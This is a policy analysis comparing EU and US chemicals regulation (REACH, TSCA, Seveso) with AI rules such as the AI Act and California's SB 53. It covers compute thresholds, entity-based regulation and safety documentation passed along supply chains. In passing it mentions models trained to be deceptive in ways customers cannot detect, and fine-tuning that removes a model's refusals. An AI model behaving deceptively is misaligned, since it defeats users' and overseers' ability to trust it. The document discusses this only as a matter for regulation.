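The tonnage bands partly reflect what companies can afford. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the white paper that proposed REACH, estimated that a basic set of tests would cost about €85,000 per substance. That is €8,500 a tonne for a company that makes 10 tonnes a year, and less than €950 a tonne for one that makes 90. The paper argued that sales of a low-volume substance would not pay for extensive testing. Tonnage therefore serves as a proxy both for how many people may come into contact with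 a substance and for the seller's ability to pay for studying it.

Production volume is a weak guide to how much of a chemical people take in. In *Intake to Production Ratio*, Nazaroff, Weschler and colleagues (2012) used urine samples to estimate Americans' intake of nine chemicals, then divided it by the amount that companies made or imported. For every million grams of bisphenol A made or imported, people took in about 0.6 grams. For methyl paraben, a preservative, they took in more than 180,000 grams. People took in at least 67 times as much methyl paraben as bisphenol A, although companies supplied at least 4,600 times as much bisphenol A. This is probably because manufacturers turn most bisphenol A into plastics and resins, which release little of it. The methyl paraben estimate is uncertain because small producers did not have to report their output, but the ratios for the other eight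 chemicals still differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

Tonnage is a better guide to exposure at high volumes. *Addressing systemic problems with exposure assessments to protect the public's health* argues that once companies make or import 500 tons of a chemical a year in the US, some people are almost certainly exposed, and regulators should not wait for urine tests to prove it. Only a minute fraction of bisphenol A reached people, for example, but average intake was still 5.6 micrograms a day.

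The errors matter most for substances made in small quantities. *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step* points out that a very toxic substance made in quantities below 1 tonne may cause more trouble than a mild one made in bulk. REACH does not require anyone to register the smaller quantity. Because the law counts tonnes per company, twelve importers who each bring in 0.9 tonnes can put 10.8 tonnes on the market without registering. In the lowest band above 1 tonne, the required tests leave out most long-term effects. *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* examined ECHA's database of more than 20,000 registered substances and found data on every area of health concern for only 19%. For 62%, the data covered only acute exposure, allergy and genetic damage. These gaps are separate from the poor dossiers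 that German reviewers found, since a company can comply fully in the lowest band and still report nothing about cancer.

### Polymers and other exemptions

ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) lists the substances that companies need not register. They include ingredients of food and medicines, which other laws cover, and recycled substances that somebody has already registered. REACH does not apply at all to waste or radioactive substances.

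Polymers are the largest exemption. A polymer is a long molecule built from smaller units called monomers, and all the common plastics are polymers. Under Article 6 of REACH, a company that makes or imports a polymer does not have to register it, but must register its monomers if nobody further up the supply chain has done so, they make up at least 2% of the polymer by weight, and their quantity reaches 1 tonne a year. The reasoning is that large molecules enter living cells less easily than small ones, and that companies make too many polymers to test each one. The Commission may propose registration for some polymers once it has a practical way to choose which ones.

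Legislators also hoped that the exemption would keep polymer research going. In a 2011 survey of 500 chemical companies, reported in the European Commission's *General Report on REACH* (2013), most thought that the exemption had not increased innovation. This doesn't show that it failed, since its aim was to prevent a decline in research.

### Substances already on sale

TSCA let about 62,000 chemicals onto its inventory without review because companies already sold them when the system began. By 2005 the list had grown to more than 82,000, according to GAO, so three-quarters of it had never gone through EPA's review of new chemicals. But the list overstates what people encounter. An older EPA web page, *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals*, estimated that companies were still making or selling only about 15,000 of the 70,000 chemicals then listed.

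Europe had a similar divide before REACH. Companies reported 100,106 substances on the market in September 1981, and these were exempt from the tests required for newer ones. Twenty years later, the old substances still made up more than 99% of the volume sold. Authorities had put about 140 of them on a priority list for full risk assessment and had finished only a few, as the European Commission acknowledged in its white paper. Officials could order tests only after showing that a substance might present a serious risk, the same circular requirement that American regulators faced.

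REACH ended the exemption in three stages. Companies had to register existing substances above 1,000 tonnes, along with suspected causes of cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, by the end of 2010. The deadline for those above 100 tonnes was 2013, according to *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances*, and for those down to 1 tonne it was 2018. The white paper had proposed finishing in 2012. Existing substances in the lowest band still face lighter requirements than new ones. They need only physical data unless there are signs that they are especially hazardous, or that they are hazardous and their use spreads them widely. reachonline.eu's *Annex VII* shows that a new substance needs the full set of tests for that band.

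### Whether old substances gained from strict rules for new ones

Critics of this kind of exemption argue that it keeps older, more harmful products in use, because a company can keep selling an untested chemical more cheaply than it can launch a better one. The American regulator, EPA, accepted part of this criticism. It explained that to control an existing chemical, it had to find that the chemical "will present" an unreasonable risk, based on conclusive data about that chemical. For a new one, it only had to find that the chemical "may present" such a risk, and it could use data about similar molecules. EPA could therefore restrict a new chemical while an equally or more toxic old one stayed on sale without controls, and it worried that customers would then think the old one was safer.

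*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers*, a 1983 essay in the AEI Journal on Government and Society, found the same pattern across American risk regulation. Agencies mostly screened new hazards before they reached the market and set standards for old ones. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber, 2011), which includes case studies of trucks and pesticides, found the distinction still built into much of American environmental law.

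Testing requirements seem to have reduced the number of new substances. Europe required tests on new substances made in amounts as small as 10 kilograms a year, and recorded some 2,700 of them in the two decades after 1981, or about 135 a year. The US required no tests, and companies there brought about 20,000 new chemicals into production between 1979 and 2005, or more than 700 a year. The two lists define a substance differently, so the gap exaggerates the effect of testing to an unknown degree. But the European Commission concluded that the old notification system had hindered the development of "new and often safer chemicals".

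After REACH brought old and new substances under one system and raised the threshold to 1 tonne, registrations for new substances averaged 477 a year up to the end of 2011. This looks like a recovery, but the figure may count some substances more than once because several companies can register the same one. The European Commission reported that nearly half the companies in the 2011 survey said unequal treatment had been a problem, and a third said REACH had dealt with it effectively. More than 60% said complying with REACH had taken resources away from research.

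The old European rules fairly clearly discouraged new substances, but there is much less evidence that they kept worse ones in use. These figures include no example of a safer chemical that a company abandoned because of the rules. New substances are also not necessarily safe. European tests found about 70% of them to be dangerous, and nobody could calculate the same percentage for the old substances because most had no comparable tests.

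The dispute continues in the US, where the 2016 amendments tightened the review of new chemicals. Engler (2025), a consultant who had helped clients with hundreds of new-chemical filings, told a House subcommittee that EPA's approach had stifled innovation and slowed the adoption of more sustainable chemicals. EDF, an environmental group, replies to such arguments that Congress wanted to protect innovation only where it creates no unreasonable risk. That is a fair reading of the statute, but it doesn't settle whether the reviews keep safer products off the market.

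Shavell (2008) makes a respectable case for exempting existing products from new rules, but it does not work well for test data. He imagines a factory that has already installed a smoke scrubber when a better and cheaper model appears. Replacing the old scrubber costs the full price of the new one but removes only a little more smoke, so it may be best for society to require the new model only in new factories. A toxicity study, however, costs about the same for an old chemical as for a new one, and its results are worth more if people are already breathing the old one. Shavell's factory had also obeyed an earlier rule, while most chemicals on the first TSCA inventory had never been subject to one.

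### Compute thresholds for AI

The European and Californian laws both use training compute to decide which models or developers have extra duties.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose model | As a guide, more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Also model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
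| SB 53, frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A basic report when deploying a new model, and incident reports |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | As above, plus more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates | Also a published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk |

The 10^23 figure comes from guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. The Act itself contains no number for general-purpose models. A model that reaches the systemic-risk threshold is presumed to pose systemic risks. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing them, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. California's figure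 is fixed in the statute, though a state department must recommend updates each year from 2027.

REACH uses tonnage to indicate both how dangerous a substance might be and whether its producer can afford the full set of duties. SB 53 uses separate measures, compute for a model's potential danger and revenue for its developer's ability to afford the duties. A new company with a very large model and no sales therefore has lighter duties, even though its model may be as capable as any other.

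Models on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This resembles the REACH phase-in, except that every old model has the same deadline, however widely people use it. The delay probably matters less than it did for solvents, because developers replace their leading models within months. In California the reporting duty applies when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model released earlier can stay on sale indefinitely without a report, as old chemicals did under TSCA. The developer's general safety framework may still cover it.

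The AI Act also exempts open-source models from some duties if anyone may freely use, modify and share them and their weights (the numbers that training produces) and architecture are public. Their providers do not have to write the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and they lose the exemption if the model has systemic risk. The exemption makes sense where outsiders can learn what they need from the model itself, but they can learn little from the weights about how the developer trained and tested it. SB 53 has no such exemption, and REACH has no equivalent for a chemical whose formula is public.

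### Compute and tonnage as stand-ins

Tonnage roughly measures exposure, which is one half of the risk ratio, but not toxicity. Compute roughly measures the other half, hazard, so a compute threshold doesn't account for how many people use a model or for what. An AI threshold that worked like a tonnage band would count users, which the AI Act does only as a secondary criterion when the Commission considers designating a model.

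The capability that developers get from a given amount of compute keeps rising, so a compute threshold goes out of date in a way that a tonnage threshold does not, since a tonne of solvent will be as toxic in 2036 as it is in 2026. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous capability halves every year, an invented rate. A model that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would need about 6 × 10^23 in 2029, far below the systemic-risk threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also catch more models that are no longer near the frontier.

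Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) gives an early example. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

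Such models also perform better when they have more computing time to work on a question. Neither the European nor the Californian threshold counts this computation, because it takes place after training. A customer can also make a model more capable by connecting it to other software or running many copies together. The total effect therefore depends on choices made after the developer has added up its training compute.

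REACH covers monomers but not the polymers that companies make from them, which is often reasonable because polymers release little of the monomers bonded into them. Compute thresholds likewise apply to individual models but not to systems built from several. Combining models, however, tends to add capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model because each took less compute to train. The parallel with polymers is an inference, but it suggests that an exemption for assembled products is harder to justify in AI than in chemistry.

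They also list difficulties in counting compute, such as whether a developer should include the computation that produced synthetic training data or a training run that failed. The laws answer some of these questions. The AI Act's preamble counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Tonnage needs counting rules too, and ECHA's guidance devotes several sections to mixtures, intermediates and imported goods. Regulators can therefore manage the accounting problems, but they will have to revise any threshold repeatedly because the capability that a given amount of compute produces keeps changing.

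### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large AI developers as companies. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is one that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They leave open how strict the duties should be, which could range from regular disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants. Ball worked at the White House science office when the paper appeared, but had written it before joining.

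They mainly argue that many dangers do not come from a single model. A developer may fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or hire someone who sabotages the company's security. A highly capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons may work alongside a weaker model that has this knowledge. A law about models also has to define when an updated model counts as new. Under their scheme, a company would instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it is training, storing or deploying, and would report big decisions between these reports.

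They also reject rules aimed mainly at uses, because customers can rarely detect that training has made a model deceptive, and may themselves be deceived. Such rules can be absurdly broad too. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, among other things. On their reading, a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

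Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs go through approval one by one because a pill seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Industrial chemicals are much more like drugs in this respect, which helps explain why REACH and TSCA regulate substances and have no general trigger based on company size. A small firm that makes 1,000 tonnes of a solvent must meet the same testing requirements as a multinational, although it pays lower fees.

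The nearest chemical equivalent is probably the EU's Seveso directive on major accidents, which applies to whole industrial sites. It sets a threshold quantity for each dangerous substance or category, and an operator adds up what the site holds as shares of those thresholds:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of a substance on site and Q is its threshold, and the operator adds up the ratios separately for each broad type of hazard. Suppose a site holds 30 tonnes of one toxic substance with a threshold of 50, and 120 tonnes of another with a threshold of 200. Each ratio is 0.6, which is below 1, but the total is 1.2, so the directive applies. The operator then needs a policy for preventing major accidents and, at larger quantities, a full safety report. Under a similar sum for AI, ten models trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each would total twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold, though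 no single model reaches it. The total would be a crude measure of what the ten can do together, but it would bring the company's whole operation under review.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports the case for regulating companies, because a duty on OpenAI would have applied whether or not the company meant to release the model. SB 53 already partly takes this approach. It applies to developers with a large model and high revenue, but it requires them to assess risks from internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such a hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

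The proposal's weaknesses mostly concern which companies could escape it. A company could split its research among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience treating linked firms as one, and there are so few frontier developers that any such attempt would be obvious. Deciding which research counts towards the $1 billion could be harder than the paper acknowledges, especially in a large technology company where the same engineers work on many products. The threshold would also need revising if industry budgets keep growing, though perhaps less often than one based on compute.

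A more serious gap is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer beyond making critical infrastructure more resilient. The gap is widest for models with public weights. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change or withdraw it at any time, so duties on the company can address the risk. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer has about as little control over it as a manufacturer has over a drum of solvent after delivery. For those models, the product still needs to trigger the duties, as in REACH, even if the developer is small.

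## How safety information passes from producer to user

After a drum of solvent leaves the factory, the manufacturer can affect how people use it mainly through the information supplied with it. REACH sets out what suppliers must tell their customers about a hazardous substance and what customers must tell suppliers in return. The AI Act requires less of model developers, so contracts and common practice determine much of what developers and their customers tell each other.

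### One substance from factory to workshop

Manufacturers use D4 (octamethylcyclotetrasiloxane) to make silicones, and companies in sectors such as textiles, electronics and cleaning products may also handle it. It is toxic, persists in the environment and builds up in living things, and the EU listed it as a substance of very high concern in 2018. Krause, Stoesser and colleagues chose D4 for their study of supply-chain communication, *The impact of information gaps in the supply chain on environmental exposure* (2025), because so many kinds of company handle it.

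A textile company that wants to treat fabric with D4 can describe its process to the supplier in writing. The supplier must then assess that use or give the health or environmental reasons why it cannot support it. Some trade associations spare their members this step by publishing "use maps", which describe the typical conditions in their sector. *Optimizing the benefit of REACH worker exposure assessments* (Otten, Marquart and colleagues, 2022) describes these maps. It is a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, funded by the chemical industry's European research programme.

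The supplier next works out the conditions that make the use safe. For most hazardous substances, these are conditions that keep the risk characterisation ratio below 1. For D4, the supplier must also recommend ways to minimise releases into the environment, because the substance lasts a long time there. The supplier writes up the results as an exposure scenario, which covers operating conditions, such as how long a task lasts, and protective measures, such as air extraction or gloves. The environmental part gives daily and annual limits on releases, along with any filters or wastewater treatment the user needs and how effective they must be.

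The supplier attaches the scenarios to a safety data sheet, which has sixteen standard sections, including hazard classification, first aid, storage and disposal. A sheet with scenarios attached is called an extended safety data sheet. The supplier must give it to the customer free of charge by the first delivery. If the supplier learns of a new hazard, or of anything that affects the protective measures, it must update the sheet immediately and send the new version to everyone it has supplied in the past twelve months.

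The textile company then has to compare the scenario with its own process. ECHA's *Guidance for downstream users* (2014) breaks this into checks of the use, the activities and the conditions. The conditions need not match exactly if the supplier has provided a method for "scaling", or offsetting one difference with another. A scenario might allow eight hours of spraying with extraction that removes 90% of the vapour. A workshop whose extraction removes only 80% lets twice as much vapour through, so it could spray for four hours and keep the daily exposure the same.

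Under Article 39 of REACH, the company has twelve months to comply after receiving a data sheet with the substance's registration number. Workplace safety law applies in the meantime. DGUV's *Extended safety data sheet (eSDS)*, advice from Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that a company whose use is missing from the scenario may ask its supplier to prepare one that covers it.

### Mixing several substances

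Many workplaces never receive an exposure scenario, because they buy mixtures. The formulator gets a separate data sheet for each hazardous ingredient and must combine them into one sheet for the product. REACH requires the formulator to pass on the relevant information from the ingredients' scenarios, but not necessarily as a scenario. Of the formulators inspected across the EU in 2017, 78% put this information in the main body of the sheet, 24% attached it separately, and some did both (ECHA, *REF-5 Project Report*, 2018).

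Combining the scenarios requires more than copying them. In an invented example, a worker sprays a mixture of three solvents, which together put 50 milligrams of vapour into each cubic metre of air.

| Ingredient | Exposure (mg/m³) | Safe level (mg/m³) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent A | 35 | 100 | 0.35 |
| Solvent B | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Solvent C | 5 | 25 | 0.20 |
| All three | 50 | – | 1.05 |

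Each supplier could truthfully describe this use of its own solvent as safe. But if all three solvents damage the liver, the worker's combined ratio is slightly too high, and only the formulator knows enough to notice. An industry method called Lead Component Identification simplifies the formulator's task by basing the advice on the scenario for the ingredient that contributes most to the danger. This works if the same measures also control the other ingredients. Here the lead component is solvent B, whose ratio of 0.5 is well below the limit, so advice based on B alone would not address the combined risk. Choosing gloves is also difficult, because a material that keeps out one solvent may let another through.

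Errors can also make a mixture look more dangerous than it is. A representative of Dutch paint and glue makers told Otten and colleagues that when suppliers of raw materials choose values at the high end of a wide range, the formulator's calculation for the product also comes out too high. Customers who get exaggerated warnings about everything may stop reading them.

The 2017 inspections did not formally cover data sheets for mixtures, but inspectors who saw them reported that they were poor and often left out required information or uses. The European Commission concluded in its 2018 review of REACH that poor exposure scenarios for individual substances were getting in the way of safety information for mixtures, which formulators base on those scenarios.

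### What inspectors found

The 2017 project was the most direct test of exposure scenarios. Inspectors visited 898 companies in 29 countries, including 519 that they examined as users of chemicals. They found that 18% of the companies had broken at least one of the rules. They also found that 93% of suppliers had passed on scenarios where they had them, but 24% of users had not received an extended safety data sheet for the hazardous substance they were using. Nearly all of these users had an ordinary sheet without scenarios, and 92% had not asked the supplier why. The supplier and user figures come from different groups of companies, so they can't be used to work out where the scenarios went missing.

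The inspectors checked whether the information existed and was consistent, but not whether it was correct. ECHA staff separately checked the correctness of 50 chemical safety reports and 82 exposure scenarios, covering 42 substances. They found wrong exposure estimates, missing scenarios and protective measures too vague to follow, and ECHA concluded that such poor information defeated the purpose of the scenarios. The sample was small, and ECHA had not chosen it to be representative. Still, in 63% of the cases that inspectors compared, the supplier had copied the scenarios word for word from its safety report, so any mistakes in the report would have reached customers.

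Even accurate scenarios can be hard to use. Of the companies that answered the question, 77% sent the same set of scenarios to every customer. A third of the extended sheets contained more than ten scenarios and a few more than fifty, often without a table of contents. Inspectors also complained of stock phrases too general to apply, and of sheets that gave different safe levels for the same substance in different places. Some scenarios specified the percentage by which ventilation should reduce exposure, which users had no way to check.

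Other projects examined the data sheets themselves. An EU-wide project in 2011 and 2012 inspected 1,181 companies, mostly small or medium-sized. ECHA's *Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published* states that 67% of the companies had broken at least one provision of REACH or of the related regulation on classification and labelling. ECHA (2019) reported that about half of the project's 4,500 data sheets had defects. Krause and colleagues give lower defect rates, between 11% and 18%, for each of the five sections that inspectors examined, with the section on exposure controls the worst.

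In 2023, inspectors in 28 countries checked more than 2,500 safety data sheets, partly to enforce new requirements. ECHA said in a podcast about the results that 35% of the sheets broke the rules. Suppliers failed to provide a sheet in only about 4% of cases, but 27% of the sheets contained information that inspectors considered incorrect or implausible, and 18% lacked exposure scenarios required by law. The overall rate found a decade earlier was 52%, but the chair of the project's working group warned that the projects had checked different things under different rules.

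The chair also suggested that a third of workers might be unable to use their chemicals safely as a result. The figures do not support this, because the defects ranged from wrong hazard classifications, which could well hurt someone, to missing product codes. None of these projects measured how much of a chemical workers breathed in. In 2017, most users told inspectors that they had applied the measures in the scenarios, but few published results test this claim directly. Freyr Solutions' *ECHA announces next EU-wide REACH enforcement project focused on worker chemical safety* reports that inspectors will check measures in workplaces in 2027, with results due in 2028.

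Faulty data sheets also occur outside REACH. Krause and colleagues describe an American study by the BlueGreen Alliance and Clearya, which found inaccurate hazard warnings in 30% of more than 650 sheets. Sheets from European companies did comparatively well, though 12% of the relevant ones omitted the fact that an ingredient could cause cancer. Large manufacturers made such mistakes about as often as others, so a lack of money or staff probably doesn't fully explain them.

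### Length, cost and small firms

Otten and colleagues interviewed staff at Dutch companies of very different sizes, along with trade associations and two companies that register substances. Nearly everyone thought the scenarios were too long and complex. One large company turned its data sheets into short instruction cards for each workplace, but an operator there who trained new staff said he mainly showed them what to do. A self-employed handyman had no safety document except the label on a bottle of cleaning agent, and he did not know that the polyurethane foam and construction glue he worked with could harm him.

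Updated data sheets often did not reach users. A supplier might send a sheet with the first delivery and nothing with later ones, or send a new version to the customer's sales department, which did not forward it. Some users therefore relied on sheets that were years out of date. The study covered too few companies to show how common these problems are, but workshop participants from other European countries recognised them.

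The European Commission found in its 2018 review of REACH that exposure scenarios had improved communication, but that many companies, especially smaller ones, considered them too technical and burdensome. The EEB, a federation of environmental groups that supports strict chemicals rules, quotes a Commission finding that registration and extended safety data sheets, which include these scenarios, account for most of the direct costs of REACH. Its *Position paper on the REACH review 2018* (2019) also quotes the Commission's view that the benefits justify the costs.

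Small firms have the least capacity to interpret exposure scenarios and often work with the most complicated products, because they tend to buy mixtures. Otten and colleagues recommend giving them short instructions in plain language and leaving the technical detail for specialists. They also want suppliers to send data sheets in a digital form that software can update and tailor to each user. A Dutch government paper published by Officiële Bekendmakingen lists a mandatory digital format as a possible element of a REACH revision. This would make it easier to update data sheets and find the right scenario, but it would not correct errors in the exposure estimates.

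### Reporting back to the supplier

REACH also requires companies to send safety information back up the supply chain. Under Article 34, a company that learns of a new hazard must tell its supplier, whatever the substance is used for. It must also report any information that casts doubt on the data sheet's protective measures for a use the sheet covers. Distributors must pass these reports on so that they eventually reach a company that can correct the assessment.

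The 2017 inspections suggest that companies report problems to their suppliers when the law requires it. Among formulators, distributors and similar suppliers, 18% had found some recommended measures inappropriate or unnecessary, and 98% of those had told their own supplier. 43% had found a use that the supplier's sheet did not cover, but only 30% of those had reported it. REACH gives companies a right to report such uses but generally does not require them to. The comparison covers few companies, and they may have overstated their compliance to inspectors, but the difference is large.

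One company that registers substances told Otten and colleagues that its customers had no motive to report how they used its products. They would have to measure and describe processes that might be commercially sensitive, and would get nothing in return. Without those reports, the company had to guess at the uses or write thousands of scenarios to cover every possibility. Users tended to complain that the information they received was poor, while registrants complained that users could not interpret it.

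Researchers have trouble getting answers too. Krause and colleagues contacted more than 300 industry representatives who might handle safety data on D4. Nine replied, too few to show whether communication about D4 was failing systematically.

### Documents that accompany an AI model

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to make documentation available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system that can use it, its usage policy, the technical requirements for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data.

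This documentation resembles a safety data sheet without exposure scenarios. The developer must describe the model's intended tasks but need not assess each customer's use. The annex does not list test results, although the developer must document them for the AI Office. A chemical supplier that has carried out a full safety assessment must give customers the resulting safe levels in the data sheet. An integrator might argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without test results, but the Act does not settle the point.

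The closest thing to an exposure scenario is the instructions for use that Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers, one step further down the chain. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight it needs. A software firm that sells a recruitment system can write them for that one purpose, whereas a chemical registrant may have to cover dozens of uses. But the firm needs facts about the underlying model that only the model's developer has, much as a formulator needs its suppliers' data. For high-risk systems, the Act requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the firm will get.

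| Information | From and to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Developer to integrator | EU law, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Further answers on request, normally within 14 days | Developer to integrator | Voluntary, under the EU Code of Practice |
| Instructions for use | System provider to deployer | EU law for high-risk systems |
| Usage policy | Developer to customer | Contract; EU law makes the developer disclose the policy but does not set its terms |
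| Published model report, or "system card" | Developer to the public | Custom, but California requires a report from frontier developers, as New York will from 2027 |
| Serious incident in a high-risk system | Deployer to system provider and authorities | EU law |
| Fault in the underlying model | Integrator to developer | Mostly contract or custom |

The last two rows show a gap in reporting to the model's developer. A deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous even when used as instructed must stop using it and inform both the provider and the authorities. This is stricter than Article 34 of REACH, which only requires a user to tell its supplier. But the AI Act does not expressly require the system's provider to pass the report on to the model's developer. If one flaw in a model affected twenty recruitment and medical products, regulators could receive a report on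 each without anyone telling the developer. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to tell integrators and users how to report serious incidents to them, but this helps only if the integrator or user recognises the model as the cause.

No inspection results comparable to ECHA's exist yet for AI documentation, so the best guides to how well such documentation will work are the incentives and what happened with chemicals.

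### Disclaimers, checks and trade secrets

Model developers have at least as much reason as chemical suppliers to write general warnings. They have many customers, cannot foresee every use and may worry about being held responsible for a use they didn't foresee. It takes little effort to tell everyone to check important answers or to ban medical use in the usage policy. Article 25 of the Act gives developers another reason to write bans. If a customer turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly prohibited that change. Some bans will reflect real dangers. Others will leave a hospital with the same product and less information about it, so regulators should ask developers which uses they have tested as well as which they forbid.

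Integrators can check some of what developers tell them by testing the model. A recruitment firm, for example, can send a model thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the scores change. Such tests are less likely to catch rare failures or behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, and the firm must repeat them when the developer changes the model. Small deployers may not test at all. An employer with ten staff is also unlikely to read a system card of more than a hundred pages, just as a handyman is unlikely to read the exposure scenario for a chemical he uses.

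Trade secrets limit what developers disclose. Article 53(1)(b) expressly protects intellectual property and confidential business information, so a developer can withhold details of its training data or methods. Chemical companies also keep recipes secret, but they must still state a product's hazard classes, from which customers learn what harm it can do without learning the full recipe. AI has no agreed hazard classes, but results from standard tests could serve a similar purpose. A developer can publish how often a model invents medical facts without explaining how it trained the model. Secrecy also affects what users report to producers, because a bank may be as reluctant to describe its fraud checks to a model developer as a factory is to describe its process to a chemical supplier.

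### What a developer can see on its own servers

When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer receives every request, so it could automatically collect much of the information that REACH tries to obtain through voluntary reports. Chemical manufacturers have no similar record, and a registrant may have to guess how people use its products. A model developer can find out which tasks people use the model for, notice uses that its documentation does not cover and write advice for them. It can also enforce its usage policy by cutting off a customer, while a chemical supplier that advises against a use may never learn that somebody ignored the advice.

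But the developer sees only part of each use. It may receive a CV and return a score without learning whether the employer rejected the applicant or whether a person reviewed the decision. In terms of the risk ratio, it can count contacts with the model but often cannot tell how much harm each could do. Some business customers also negotiate terms under which the developer keeps no record of their requests, and others reach the model through a cloud company. Privacy law restricts what developers may do with the records they keep. Developers also have a reason not to look closely at how customers use their models, because they may find problems that they then have to deal with. So access to the servers cannot replace a duty on integrators to report faults, though it weakens a developer's excuse that it could not have known about a common misuse.

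A developer that releases a model's weights for download can no longer directly observe how the model is used. Like a chemical manufacturer, it then depends on documents to influence users and on reports to learn what they are doing. However, the AI Act's open-source exemption may free it from writing the documents for integrators.

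## When the user changes the product or its use

A supplier can assess only the product it sells and the uses it knows about. A customer may later spray a solvent that the supplier assessed for sealed equipment, or fine-tune a model until it answers requests that its developer trained it to refuse. REACH lets the solvent's user assess the new use itself, while TSCA may require EPA to review it first. The AI Act has a rule for companies that change AI systems, and Commission guidelines add one for companies that change models.

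### Uses that the supplier has not covered

Under Article 37 of REACH, a user whose work falls outside the supplier's exposure scenario can ask the supplier to assess the use. If the substance is registered, the supplier must respond before the next delivery or within a month of the request, whichever is later. The user can also change its process to match the conditions in the scenario, find a supplier whose scenario covers the use, or replace the substance. If none of these options suits, the user can write its own chemical safety report.

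The user does not have to repeat the toxicity tests for this report. Under ECHA's guidance, the user reviews the supplier's hazard information, describes its own conditions of use in a new exposure scenario, estimates the exposure and characterises the risk.

The user keeps the report and sends ECHA only a notification, which identifies the company, the substance and the supplier and briefly describes the use. Under *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, the notification must also propose any new vertebrate tests the user considers necessary. After receiving a data sheet with the registration number, the user has six months to notify ECHA and twelve months to finish the report. ECHA does not approve the use, so a mistake in the user's calculation could go unnoticed for years.

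Many users do not have to write a safety report. They are exempt if the substance is not hazardous enough to require a safety data sheet, if the supplier did not have to write a safety report either, or if a mixture contains very little of the substance. They are also exempt if they apply conditions at least as strict as the supplier's, use less than a tonne of the substance a year in total, or use it for product research and control the risks. Users who rely on the one-tonne or research exemption must still notify ECHA.

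Few companies notified ECHA in the early years. ECHA's *Overview of downstream user reports* counts 313 notifications from 120 companies between May 2011, when reporting began, and December 2013. Users gave their own safety report as the reason in 288 of these and claimed the one-tonne exemption in the other 25. By far the most common explanation for writing a report was that the supplier had not covered the use even though the user had asked it to. Only five cases involved a use that the supplier advised against.

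These figures are old, and companies had not yet registered most low-volume substances at the time. Some users whose uses were not covered will have solved the problem in one of the cheaper ways. But in more than two and a half years, ECHA recorded no notifications from users relying on the research exemption or disagreeing with a supplier's hazard classification, both of which users must report. It is hard to believe that neither happened anywhere in the EU. Some companies probably did not know they had to notify, or chose not to.

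### Significant new uses under TSCA

Under section 5 of TSCA, EPA can require a company to submit a new use of a chemical for review before that use begins. EPA first issues a "significant new use rule", which names the chemical and the uses EPA considers new. *Inhance Technologies, L.L.C. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a ruling on these powers by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lists four factors that EPA must consider: the projected volume, any change in the type of exposure, any increase in its size or duration, and the expected methods of making, processing, distributing and disposing of the chemical.

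Once the rule is in force, a company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it makes or processes the chemical for a listed use. As with a new chemical, the company must then wait for EPA's finding. EPA must restrict the activity by order unless it finds that the activity is not likely to present an unreasonable risk.

EPA often uses significant new use rules to apply the restrictions in an order to companies that the order does not bind. If EPA orders the manufacturer of a new chemical to keep it out of rivers, for example, a competitor could later make the same chemical without that restriction unless EPA also issued a rule. EPA therefore has 90 days after an order to start work on a rule or decide against one, as Beveridge & Diamond explains. In the first half of 2026, it published 64 final rules and 56 proposed ones, all for chemicals that had gone through its new-chemical review. The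 law also gives EPA 90 days to review each notice, but its reviews often take longer.

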